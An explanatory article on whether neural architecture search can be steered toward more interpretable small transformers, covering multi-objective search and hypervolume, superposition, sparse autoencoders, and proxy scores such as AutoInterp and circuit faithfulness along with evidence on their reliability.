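# Can neural architecture search be steered toward more interpretable models, and how are such searches scored?

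## What does an architecture search do, and what could "easier to interpret" mean?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's design, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, what operations they perform and how they connect. A program proposes designs, tests them, and uses the results to pick what to try next. The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s but stayed niche until 2017, when Zoph and Le published a search driven by reinforcement learning. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) count more than a thousand papers on the subject in the two years before their survey. Researchers mostly use NAS to find networks that predict better or need fewer computing resources to run.

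The same methods could in principle search for networks that people find easier to understand. Interpretability researchers normally try to work out what goes on inside a network after it has been trained. A search that favoured understandable designs would move part of that effort to before training. Whether this can work depends on what a search can change in a network and on which of several meanings of "easier to understand" is used.

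### The three parts of a search

White and colleagues describe NAS through three parts. The search space is the set of all designs the program may propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which of them to try next. The third part, evaluation, gives each candidate a score. In its basic form the problem reads

$$\min_{a \in A} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

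*a* is a design from the space *A*, and *w* stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the weights that give a fixed design the lowest error on the training data. The left-hand side is the search, which compares the trained designs by their error on held-out data. Searches take so much computation because one optimisation is nested inside the other.

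People choose the search space, and that choice determines much of the outcome. Common spaces hold anything from a few thousand designs to more than 10<sup>20</sup>. A small space built around known good designs is quick to search but unlikely to contain anything surprising. Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, suspect that narrow spaces are the reason no search discovered self-attention before people did. DARTS, a popular space for image classifiers, contains only arrangements of repeated convolution cells, so no search in it could find a transformer. Woehrle and colleagues' own space, einspaceAR, is far broader and builds sequence models from basic operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and permutation. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes systems that loosen the limits further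 by having a language model write or edit the architecture code directly. It also proposes a system in which the language model builds a bounded space for a conventional search. Whatever score it uses, a search can find a more interpretable model only if its space contains one.

Woehrle and colleagues use regularised evolution as their search strategy. The program keeps a population of designs, draws a random sample from it, copies the fittest member of the sample with a random change, and discards the oldest design in the population. Other searches use reinforcement learning or gradient descent. Plain random sampling can perform nearly as well. *A Survey on Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search* (Shariatzadeh, Fathy and colleagues, 2023) notes that the creators of NASNet, a well-known search for image classifiers, found their reinforcement learner only slightly better than random search.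 A good result may therefore be due more to the search space than to the strategy, and a comparison with random sampling can test this.

Most of the computation in an architecture search goes into evaluating candidates. NASNet took 2,000 GPU-days. Its successor ENAS cut this to about seven hours on one GPU by letting all candidates share one set of weights instead of training each from scratch. Weight sharing usually involves training one large network, the supernet, that contains every candidate, and then extracting candidates from it for testing. Another shortcut is to predict each candidate's score. *LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a search for small language models that run on phones and similar devices, trained a predictor on the measured losses of about 2,000 random designs. On designs it had not seen, the predictor's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.75, compared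 with 0.54 for a random forest, a standard statistical method. A correlation of 0.75 is high enough to guide a search, though the predicted ranking is far from exact.

### What a search can vary in a small transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, word pieces or characters), holds a vector of numbers for each, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write one layer, with normalisation left out, as

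$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Both operations add to the vector rather than replace it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each layer's output reaches later layers only through it.

The attention step moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads in parallel. For every position, each head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, then adds a transformed mixture of the information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a wider vector, applies an activation function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original width. The entries of the wider vector are the MLP neurons. The original transformer's activation function was ReLU, which sets negative numbers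 to zero.

A search can vary nearly all of this. Lightweight Transformer Search, which White and colleagues use as their example, chooses the number of layers (depth), the length of the residual vector (width), the size of the token embedding, the number of MLP neurons and the number of heads. Jiang and colleagues let the attention settings differ from layer to layer and drop the usual rule that ties head size to head count, which raises the number of possible attention set-ups per layer from 27 to 11,250. Searches with this much freedom produce uneven networks that few human designers would choose. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) trained a supernet of 17.3 million parameters and ran a genetic algorithm over its parts with a population of 20. The fitness measure rewarded successful imitation of a teacher and penalised the number of neurons.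 The winning encoder had 4, 1, 4, 2 and 1 heads in its five layers and 330, 125, 459, 277 and 147 MLP neurons.

Searches less often choose the activation function. White and colleagues note that nearly all popular search spaces fix it as part of each operation. The einspaceAR grammar does include activation functions among its options, such as SiLU and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. This choice may matter more for interpretability than most others.

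The models called "small" here vary widely in size. At the lower end, *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) reports on a transformer with 430,785 parameters trained on Shakespeare. It compares two, three and four layers by hand, with each version trained for two passes through a fixed subset of the data, and three layers did slightly better. Trying out a single setting at that size hardly requires a search algorithm, but one is needed when a dozen settings interact or when the search has more than one goal.

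### Searching for two things at once

A search for understandable networks must also select for accuracy, because a network that answers every question with the same word is easy to understand but useless.

A search can combine the two scores in a weighted sum, as some searches for efficient networks do. But choosing the weights requires deciding how much accuracy an understandable neuron is worth, and nobody knows that. Multi-objective search postpones the decision by returning the whole Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates, for a person to choose from. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.

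A common algorithm for this is NSGA-II, the second Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Its pseudocode fits into ten lines in *The First Proven Performance Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II* (2023). In words:

1. Create *N* random designs and score each on every objective.
2. Choose parents by small tournaments: draw two designs and keep the better-ranked one.
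3. Recombine and mutate the parents to get *N* new designs, and score those too.
4. Pool all 2*N* designs and sort them into ranks. Rank 1 holds every design that no other dominates. Set those aside, and the designs that nothing left in the pool dominates form rank 2, and so on.
5. Fill the next generation from rank 1 downwards until a rank no longer fits whole.
6. From that rank, keep the designs with the most empty space around them, then go back to step 2.

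The last step measures empty space by crowding distance, which is the sum, across all objectives, of the gap between a design's two nearest neighbours within its rank. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that preferring large gaps keeps the population diverse. Without this preference, the search could settle on twenty near-copies of one compromise.

Comparing two searches then means comparing their fronts, usually by hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Suppose accuracy and interpretability are each scaled from 0 to 1, with higher better, and a search returns designs at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8), with accuracy listed first. With the reference point at (0, 0), the first design dominates a rectangle of area 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the second dominates one of area 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The rectangles overlap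 in a region of area 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which should count only once, so the hypervolume is 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.39.

If one front dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher, and according to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) no other common measure has this property in its strict form. When neither front dominates, the choice of reference point can decide which scores higher. Suppose a second search returns a single design at (0.55, 0.7). Measured from (0, 0), its area is 0.385, just below the first search's 0.39. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets out a common rule, which pools the non-dominated designs from all searches and places the reference point a tenth of their range below the worst value on each objective. Here that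 point is (0.27, 0.47), and the same designs now give the first search about 0.019 and the second about 0.064. A hypervolume is therefore close to meaningless without its reference point, and small differences are suspect even with it.

Jiang and colleagues used NSGA-II to search for transformers with low loss and small size, and reached a hypervolume of 1.05. Uniform random sampling from the same space reached 0.97. The directed search did better, but random sampling achieved most of the same hypervolume.

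### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no standard definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people who claim it for their models often have different properties in mind. His distinctions are still used to sort models, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Two of them matter for an architecture search, and later work on neural networks adds another.

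The most literal meaning is that a person can predict what the model will do. Lipton calls this simulatability. In its strict form, someone takes the input and the parameters and works through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but the times people would accept span only a few orders of magnitude, and transformers fall well outside that range. The Shakespeare model above needs very roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. At one multiplication a second, working nonstop, that is about five days per token. Only a looser version can apply to networks of this kind, in which a person tries to predict the model's outputs from a description of it. How well people predict outputs can be measured, although no protocol has become standard. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) showed people mathematical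 formulas and counted how often they picked the right output from several options.

A model can also be called interpretable if its parts have roles one can name. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) applies the idea to neurons, layers and blocks. Lipton warns against trusting such names too readily, because what a part means can depend on the rest of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system.

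In the most demanding sense, a model is interpretable if researchers can reverse-engineer its computation, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They identify which parts of the network produce a given behaviour and how information flows between them, then test that account by changing a part and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

(Lipton also discusses whether we understand the training algorithm. That may be important, but the same algorithm trains every candidate in a typical search, so it can hardly favour one over another.)

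A network can easily have one of these properties without the others, so a search that optimises one won't necessarily improve the rest. A network of ten neurons may be simple enough to calculate by hand even though none of the neurons has a role anyone can describe. In a large network, every neuron might have a sensible label, but people might still be unable to explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Lipton doubted that the type of model determines how interpretable it is, since a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

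### Neurons, superposition and circuits

It is often hard to name what a single neuron represents, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron might respond to both the word "blue" and legal citations. A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test, which also requires that changing the neuron's activity changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

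The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature here means whatever inside the network corresponds to a concept. A network with more features to store than neurons cannot store each one in its own neuron. It can still store them as directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, since a space of many dimensions has room for many of them. As a result, each neuron takes part in several features.

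A wider layer may help reduce polysemantic neurons, but it isn't guaranteed to. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers who want to undo superposition after training mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, typically four to eight times as long in the middle layers of a transformer, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimises

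$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in *z*, so that only a few entries are active for each input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry usually comes much closer to having a single meaning than a neuron does. But SAEs can find tidy features in activations that involve no superposition, and many of the features they extract may have no causal effect on the model's behavior.

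A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. The parts can be attention heads and MLP layers, or features from an SAE. The best-known example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that lets a transformer continue a repeated pattern. The first head records the preceding token at each position, and the second uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset. Others trace how features led to the answer on a single prompt. Either method may explain only part of the computation, and the work required grows quickly for long or complicated behaviour. An architecture whose circuits were small and easy to find would therefore be useful, even if many of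 its neurons stayed polysemantic.

### Interpretable searches and interpretable models

The phrase "interpretable neural architecture search" can describe either the search or the network it produces. In *Disentangled Neural Architecture Search*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to make the search interpretable, because they considered the controller, the component that proposes designs, a black box. They trained it to encode each design as a list of numbers in which individual numbers control individual, recognisable properties. For example, changing the 24th number changed only the operation in the third layer, and changing the 10th changed the number of layers. The researchers could then see which properties went with high accuracy and sample more designs that had them. The search also performed well, reaching 94.21% accuracy on NASBench-101, a standard benchmark of image classifiers,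 with less than a thirteenth of the computation the baseline methods used.

Its goals, though, were accuracy and a limit on computation. Nothing in the method rewards classifiers that are easier to understand. The network a search returns may be opaque or interpretable, regardless of whether anyone understands the search itself. Steering a search toward interpretable models requires including an interpretability score among its objectives. Shariatzadeh and colleagues list accuracy, computing cost, latency, size, robustness, training time and the description length of the architecture as objectives usable in multi-objective NAS. Description length comes closest to an interpretability score, but it measures how complex the architecture is, not what the trained network does with it.

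### What the design fixes and what training decides

There is good evidence that a second objective can reshape a small transformer. Jiang and colleagues ran the same search for four kinds of hardware and got four different families of design. On two accelerators where reading stored attention data uses most of the resources, the search reduced that storage and widened the MLPs to compensate. On an ordinary data-centre GPU, it kept MLP width even across layers and used the widest attention heads of the four.

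Hardware cost is a convenient search objective because the architecture determines it, which is mostly not true of interpretability. Shariatzadeh and colleagues describe a neural network as an architecture paired with weights, and they separate objectives that the architecture determines, such as parameter count and number of operations, from those that vary between training runs, chiefly accuracy. The architecture also determines how many steps a person would need to simulate the model. But whether neurons have nameable roles and whether anyone can find clean circuits depend on the weights, and therefore on the data, the training recipe and the random starting point.

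The design still limits what training can do. In the MLP's wide layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit to inspect. The individual entries of the residual stream have no such special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the computation unchanged. The architecture therefore determines where readable neurons might be found. Barez and colleagues go further and attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness", meaning that it develops when a network's design allows it. If they are right, a search could look for designs that reduce it. But the features available to store depend on the data, and the line between design and training is somewhat arbitrary. An activation function that keeps only the ten largest values counts as architecture and a penalty on active neurons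 counts as training, though both encourage sparser activity.

When a search trains each candidate once and scores its neurons, the score depends partly on the random seed, so the search will tend to pick designs that were lucky. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim that two training runs of one design may arrive at similar algorithms. Support is weaker for the stronger claim that they arrive at the same internal representations, and recent work has found it fragile. Training several copies of each candidate and averaging their scores would help, but it would take several times as much compute. Using a supernet adds to the problem, because each candidate inherits weights that were trained to work for thousands of other candidates too. Shariatzadeh and colleagues note that these weights are sub-optimal and that the chosen design needs retraining. Its place in the accuracy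 ranking may well survive retraining, but there is no obvious reason to expect its neurons to keep the same roles.

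## How is interpretability turned into a score?

An architecture search needs an interpretability score for every candidate, and nobody can inspect thousands of networks by hand, so it would have to use a proxy score, a computable stand-in for interpretability. Some proxies count a network's parts. Others test single neurons, measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can decompose the network's activations, measure the size of its circuits, or check whether a reader can predict its outputs. Interpretability researchers developed most of these proxies to compare features or methods within one model. There is much less evidence that they work for ranking models with different architectures, as a search would require.

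### Counting parts

The scores that are easiest to compute count parts of the network. The number of layers is known before training starts, and some designs also fix the number of non-zero weights or active neurons in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the active neurons instead. Their MLPs include a TopK step, which keeps the *K* most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. In their main model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer stay active.

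Without such a limit, researchers have to measure activity on real text and decide what counts as inactive. Residual-stream values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie far from it.

Modularity measures how far a network splits into groups of parts that connect mostly among themselves. It is usually defined as the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. Computing it requires an algorithm to find the groups. A modular network might let a reader study one group at a time, but the score doesn't measure whether any group does something a person could name.

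These counts rest on the assumption that a network with fewer parts is easier to understand, which can be false when the goal is to name what each neuron does. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dense transformers with 256 and with 8,192 MLP neurons per layer. A neuron count favours the narrow model. But on AutoInterp, a test of single neurons described below, the narrow model scored 0.565 and the wide one 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. The 95% intervals only just touch, so the wide model's neurons are probably more readable.

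Counting active neurons avoids this mistake but has other problems. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work on SoLU, an activation function designed to reduce neuron activity, whose creators warned that lower activity can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token, still contain polysemantic units. Counts take little compute and are useful as a first filter, but they don't show what any part means.

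### Testing one neuron at a time

AutoInterp, short for automated interpretability, tests whether a short description of a neuron is good enough to predict when the neuron will be active. Korznikov and colleagues ran it like this:

1. Draw 100 neurons at random from the model.
2. For each neuron, collect the passages of text that activate it most, and have a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) write a description of what they have in common.
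3. Give the language model only that description and 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't, and have it sort them.
4. Record the share it sorts correctly, and average over the 100 neurons.

Suppose the description is "loud sounds", and the language model correctly identifies 9 of the 10 active passages and 8 of the 10 silent ones. The neuron then scores 17/20, or 0.85.

An AutoInterp score depends on which passages are sampled. Korznikov and colleagues sampled active test passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, which favours strong activations. But a neuron may respond strongly to one thing and more weakly to several others. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, divided activations into ten bands of strength and drew equally from each, using 40 passages to write a description and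 100 to test it. Descriptions were less accurate in the weaker bands, and the decline was steeper for some kinds of feature than for others. Two AutoInterp scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers sampled passages in the same way.

The method derives from one that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. GPT-4 read a description of a neuron and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This simulation score is more demanding than sorting passages, because the prediction has to get both the position and the strength right, and it is also much more expensive. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by switching to open models and to yes-or-no questions about passages, known as detection scoring.

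Paulo and colleagues computed detection scores for 500 features per model but simulation scores for only 50, because simulation costs more. They also used fuzzing, in which the language model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights are in the right places. The three scores don't always rise and fall together. On SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, raising the number of active features from 32 to 64 lowered the detection score from 70.2% to 67.2% and the fuzzing score from 74.6% to 71.8%, but raised the simulation score from 0.28 to 0.30. With only 50 features, that rise may well be noise, but a search that relied on simulation would have chosen 64 active features instead of 32.

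Even the method that needs less computation becomes slow when a search has to score many networks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a run on 400 neurons took 4,399 requests, with a median time of 1.15 seconds each. Sent one after another, they would take nearly an hour and a half. At that rate, scoring 400 neurons in each of 1,000 candidate networks would take more than four million requests.

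Some researchers skip the prediction test and have a language model grade features directly. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o read each feature's most activating passages and assigned a score from a written rubric. This method is simpler, but it doesn't test the feature's description on new text. The 100 graded features had already passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts, so the average score excludes features that failed them.

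Either way, the score depends only on which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that reliably responds to loud sounds gets a high score regardless of how it affects the model's output.

### How far does AutoInterp agree with people?

Citing earlier work, Korznikov and colleagues describe AutoInterp as closely aligned with human assessments. For their own check, they inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons from their sparse model and found a specific concept for each. However, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs that they also cite, warns that automated scores may miss what researchers learn by studying features manually.

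Much of the measured agreement between human and language-model judges comes from methods closely related to AutoInterp. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used intruder detection, in which a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and picks out one that doesn't belong. Across 56 features, human accuracy correlated with that of five language models at 0.64 to 0.84, lowest for the smallest model. In a smaller set of 40 features, two people's results correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. A good language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader on this task. But intruder detection doesn't involve writing a description of the feature, which is the step where AutoInterp could most easily go wrong, so these figures don't cover it.

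*From Input to Output* (2026) compared automated scores for feature descriptions with human judgments. Two researchers, who could not see the automated scores or each other's ratings, judged how plausible the explanations of 40 features were. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated score on 38 features, and the other's on 37. Raw agreement can be high simply because most features pass, although the sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high scores. The automated score also differed from the accuracy measure that AutoInterp uses.

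Agreement on rubric scores looks weaker. For *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o scored the same 100 features and differed by less than two points on most of them, but the average scores of the two best types of SAE were about half a point apart. Averaging over 100 features removes some of the disagreement, but not any GPT-4o bias that affects one type more than another. The paper describes its averages as indicative, not definitive.

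Human ratings are also imperfect. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the field has no consensus on how to gauge whether a feature is interpretable. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors rated features together and expected errors, since they might read a clear meaning into a polysemantic feature or miss an abstract feature that is hard to spot from examples.

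People and automated scores agree on large contrasts. Crowdworkers for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated the neurons most relevant to a grammar task at 30.2 out of 100 on average and the most relevant SAE features at 62.3. Paulo and colleagues report that SAE features also do much better than neurons on automated scores. The contrast was smaller in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), where five raters who didn't know which SAE a feature came from found three types of SAE about equally interpretable. AutoInterp therefore seems good enough to separate an architecture with mostly readable neurons from one with mostly unreadable ones, but a difference of a few hundredths between two candidates may not correspond to anything a person would notice.

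### Scores that need a sparse autoencoder

If a network's neurons are mostly polysemantic, researchers can score the features of an SAE trained on it. AutoInterp works on these without modification. Two other numbers measure how well the SAE represents the network. One is the average number of features active on each token, written L0. The other is the share of loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

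$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss when predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is 1.5, $H^*$ is 1.7 and $H_0$ is 4.0, the share is (1.7 − 4.0)/(1.5 − 4.0) = 0.92. A high share with few active features suggests that a person could understand most of what the network represents at that point by reading a few features at a time.

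The 0.92 depends heavily on the ablated baseline. Barez and colleagues note that researchers also use average activations or random noise in place of zeros. If average activations gave a loss of 2.0, the same SAE on the same model would recover only (1.7 − 2.0)/(1.5 − 2.0) = 0.6.

An SAE can score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of infinite width that activates one feature at a time and reconstructs everything perfectly. It could have a separate feature for every possible activation, like a dictionary with one entry for each sentence ever written.

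Training the SAE takes much of the computation needed for scoring. Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues trained their entire transformer on about 4.9 billion. SAEs are often trained on fewer tokens, but an SAE for a small candidate network can still need as much data as the network itself. Each SAE covers only one place in the network, so scoring every layer requires several.

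SAEBench was created because L0 and loss recovered are weak measures of quality. Its eight metrics include AutoInterp and loss recovered. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature signals a given concept, such as positive sentiment. RAVEL tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others, for example by making the model treat Paris as a Japanese city where people still speak French. Karvonen and colleagues designed the suite to run in one to two hours per SAE and applied it to more than 200 SAEs.

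SAEs that reconstructed better at a given L0 did not reliably score better on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at once, were slightly worse at reconstruction but clearly better at keeping concepts separate. Larger dictionaries generally improved AutoInterp scores and loss recovered, but most types of SAE got worse at separating concepts as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that no single score could combine the metrics without arbitrary weights. This supports giving a search several interpretability objectives, although each added objective makes the Pareto front larger and harder to choose from.

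The suite may also work poorly for small transformers. Several metrics test for concepts such as professions and spelling, and Karvonen and colleagues got substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, which is more than ten times larger. They suspect that the smaller model represents these concepts only weakly. A search over networks of a few million parameters would give these metrics even less to test.

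### How reliable are the SAE scores?

Later work found problems with the metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations, first by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. AutoInterp scores varied little, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise from the test. Some other metrics varied far more. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected, varied by 23% of its mean at one common setting.

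He then tested whether the metrics could distinguish between SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds, and only seven of 34 measures, not including AutoInterp, distinguished the variants better than chance. The metrics' rankings broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was 0.08 for similar SAEs. Much of a search involves choosing between similar candidates, so the second figure is more worrying, if it carries over from SAEs to architectures.

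Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed outright. The second measures how well removing features can correct a biased classifier. Under some settings, both scores got worse as the SAE trained. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for synthetic data with known features, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. AutoInterp has not had an equivalent test, because the synthetic features have no text for a language model to describe.

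Korznikov and colleagues checked SAEs against a known answer in another way and found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. Each MLP in their sparse transformer adds up the output vectors of eight active neurons, so the correct decomposition is known. They trained an SAE on one layer with the right dictionary size and number of active features. It reconstructed the activations with little error, but the average cosine similarity between a true neuron's output vector and the nearest SAE vector was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709.

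Features can also be unstable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. As they raised the number of features the SAE may use per token from 32 to 128, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare features, while reconstruction improved. Some rare features may track wording that a paraphrase is bound to change, but that alone wouldn't explain the fall. Huang and colleagues traced it mostly to features that are barely selected and drop out after a small shift. Chanin also cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. Researchers have even extracted interpretable-looking features from transformers with random weights.

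### Scoring circuits

Circuit scores measure how much of the network someone has to examine to explain a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues scored models by circuit size at a fixed loss. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task they pruned the network as far as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node, meaning each neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A switched-off node stays at its average activation.

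The score is the number of edges left in the circuit, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two remaining nodes. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues combined the edge counts across tasks with a geometric mean, which keeps one large circuit from dominating. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

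Scoring a model by circuit size assumes that smaller circuits are easier to understand, and the researchers call size "only a proxy for interpretability". They worked through three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each, and could explain what each one did, but they had chosen those three because they looked simple. The pruning algorithm is also imperfect and sometimes leaves in nodes that contribute almost nothing. Its result is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a design might score badly because it is hard to prune.

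Korznikov and colleagues used two other scores, faithfulness and completeness, which show whether a proposed circuit is the right one:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability the whole model assigns to the expected next token. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is that probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is that probability when the neurons in the circuit are set to zero instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

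The main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.983. With only an 11-neuron circuit active, the probability is about 0.940, and with the circuit removed it is about 0.195. That gives a faithfulness of 0.940/0.983 = 0.956 and a completeness of 0.195/0.983 = 0.198. Removing 11 random neurons instead leaves the probability almost unchanged.

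A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.96, but removing them left about 90% of the original probability. Other parts of the network could evidently produce the same answer, so an explanation of the three neurons would be accurate but would miss most of how the network produces it. Across the "eat" prompt and 15 others, 15 of 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median size of 12. The model gave its prediction a probability of at least 80% on all of these prompts, and less certain predictions may need larger circuits.

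The terms vary between papers. Barez and colleagues call the first quantity sufficiency and define necessity as one minus the second, so the circuit for "eat" has a necessity of 0.8. They use "completeness" only for how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, so a higher score is better. They also suggest measuring specificity, the share of a circuit's causal effect that falls on the target behaviour, because a circuit that every task depends on explains no single task well.

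### Having a reader predict the outputs

The remaining family tests simulatability directly, on inputs the reader has not seen. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If readers predict 75% of outputs correctly with the explanation and 60% without it, the utility is 0.15. Subtracting the score without the explanation matters a great deal for language models, because almost anyone would guess that "eat" comes next in the sentence about Jack without knowing anything about the network.

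Such a test comes closer than the other families to measuring what people usually mean by understanding a model. But it is slow and expensive with human readers, and the results depend on who they are. An explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa. The score also depends on both the model and the explanation, so a badly written explanation will make an interpretable model look opaque.

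Using language models as readers makes the test practical for a search. One search over tabular models has used a score of this type, the agent interpretability score. (Searches over image classifiers have used a different measure, called introspectability.) But a language model is trained to predict the next token, so it may predict a small transformer's outputs very well without an explanation, leaving little room for an explanation to help. The test would need inputs on which the small transformer does something unexpected.

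AutoInterp works in much the same way, but it measures how predictable a neuron's activity is, rather than the model's output. A network could therefore score well on it while its outputs remain hard to predict.

### Why comparing architectures is harder

Comparing two features within one model keeps most things constant, because both features respond to the same text, come from the same layer and go through the same test. If the test is too lenient, it usually inflates both scores. But two architectures may have no matching parts to compare.

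An average score over neurons doesn't settle which of two models is easier to understand, because that depends on whether the reader wants to explain the whole model or one prediction. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has 40,960 MLP neurons across its five layers, and the dense model they trained to the same loss has 5,120. AutoInterp averages over 100 neurons from each. A higher average for the sparse model means that its typical neuron is easier to describe, but explaining the whole model requires describing eight times as many neurons. However, only 40 of the sparse model's neurons are active for a single token.

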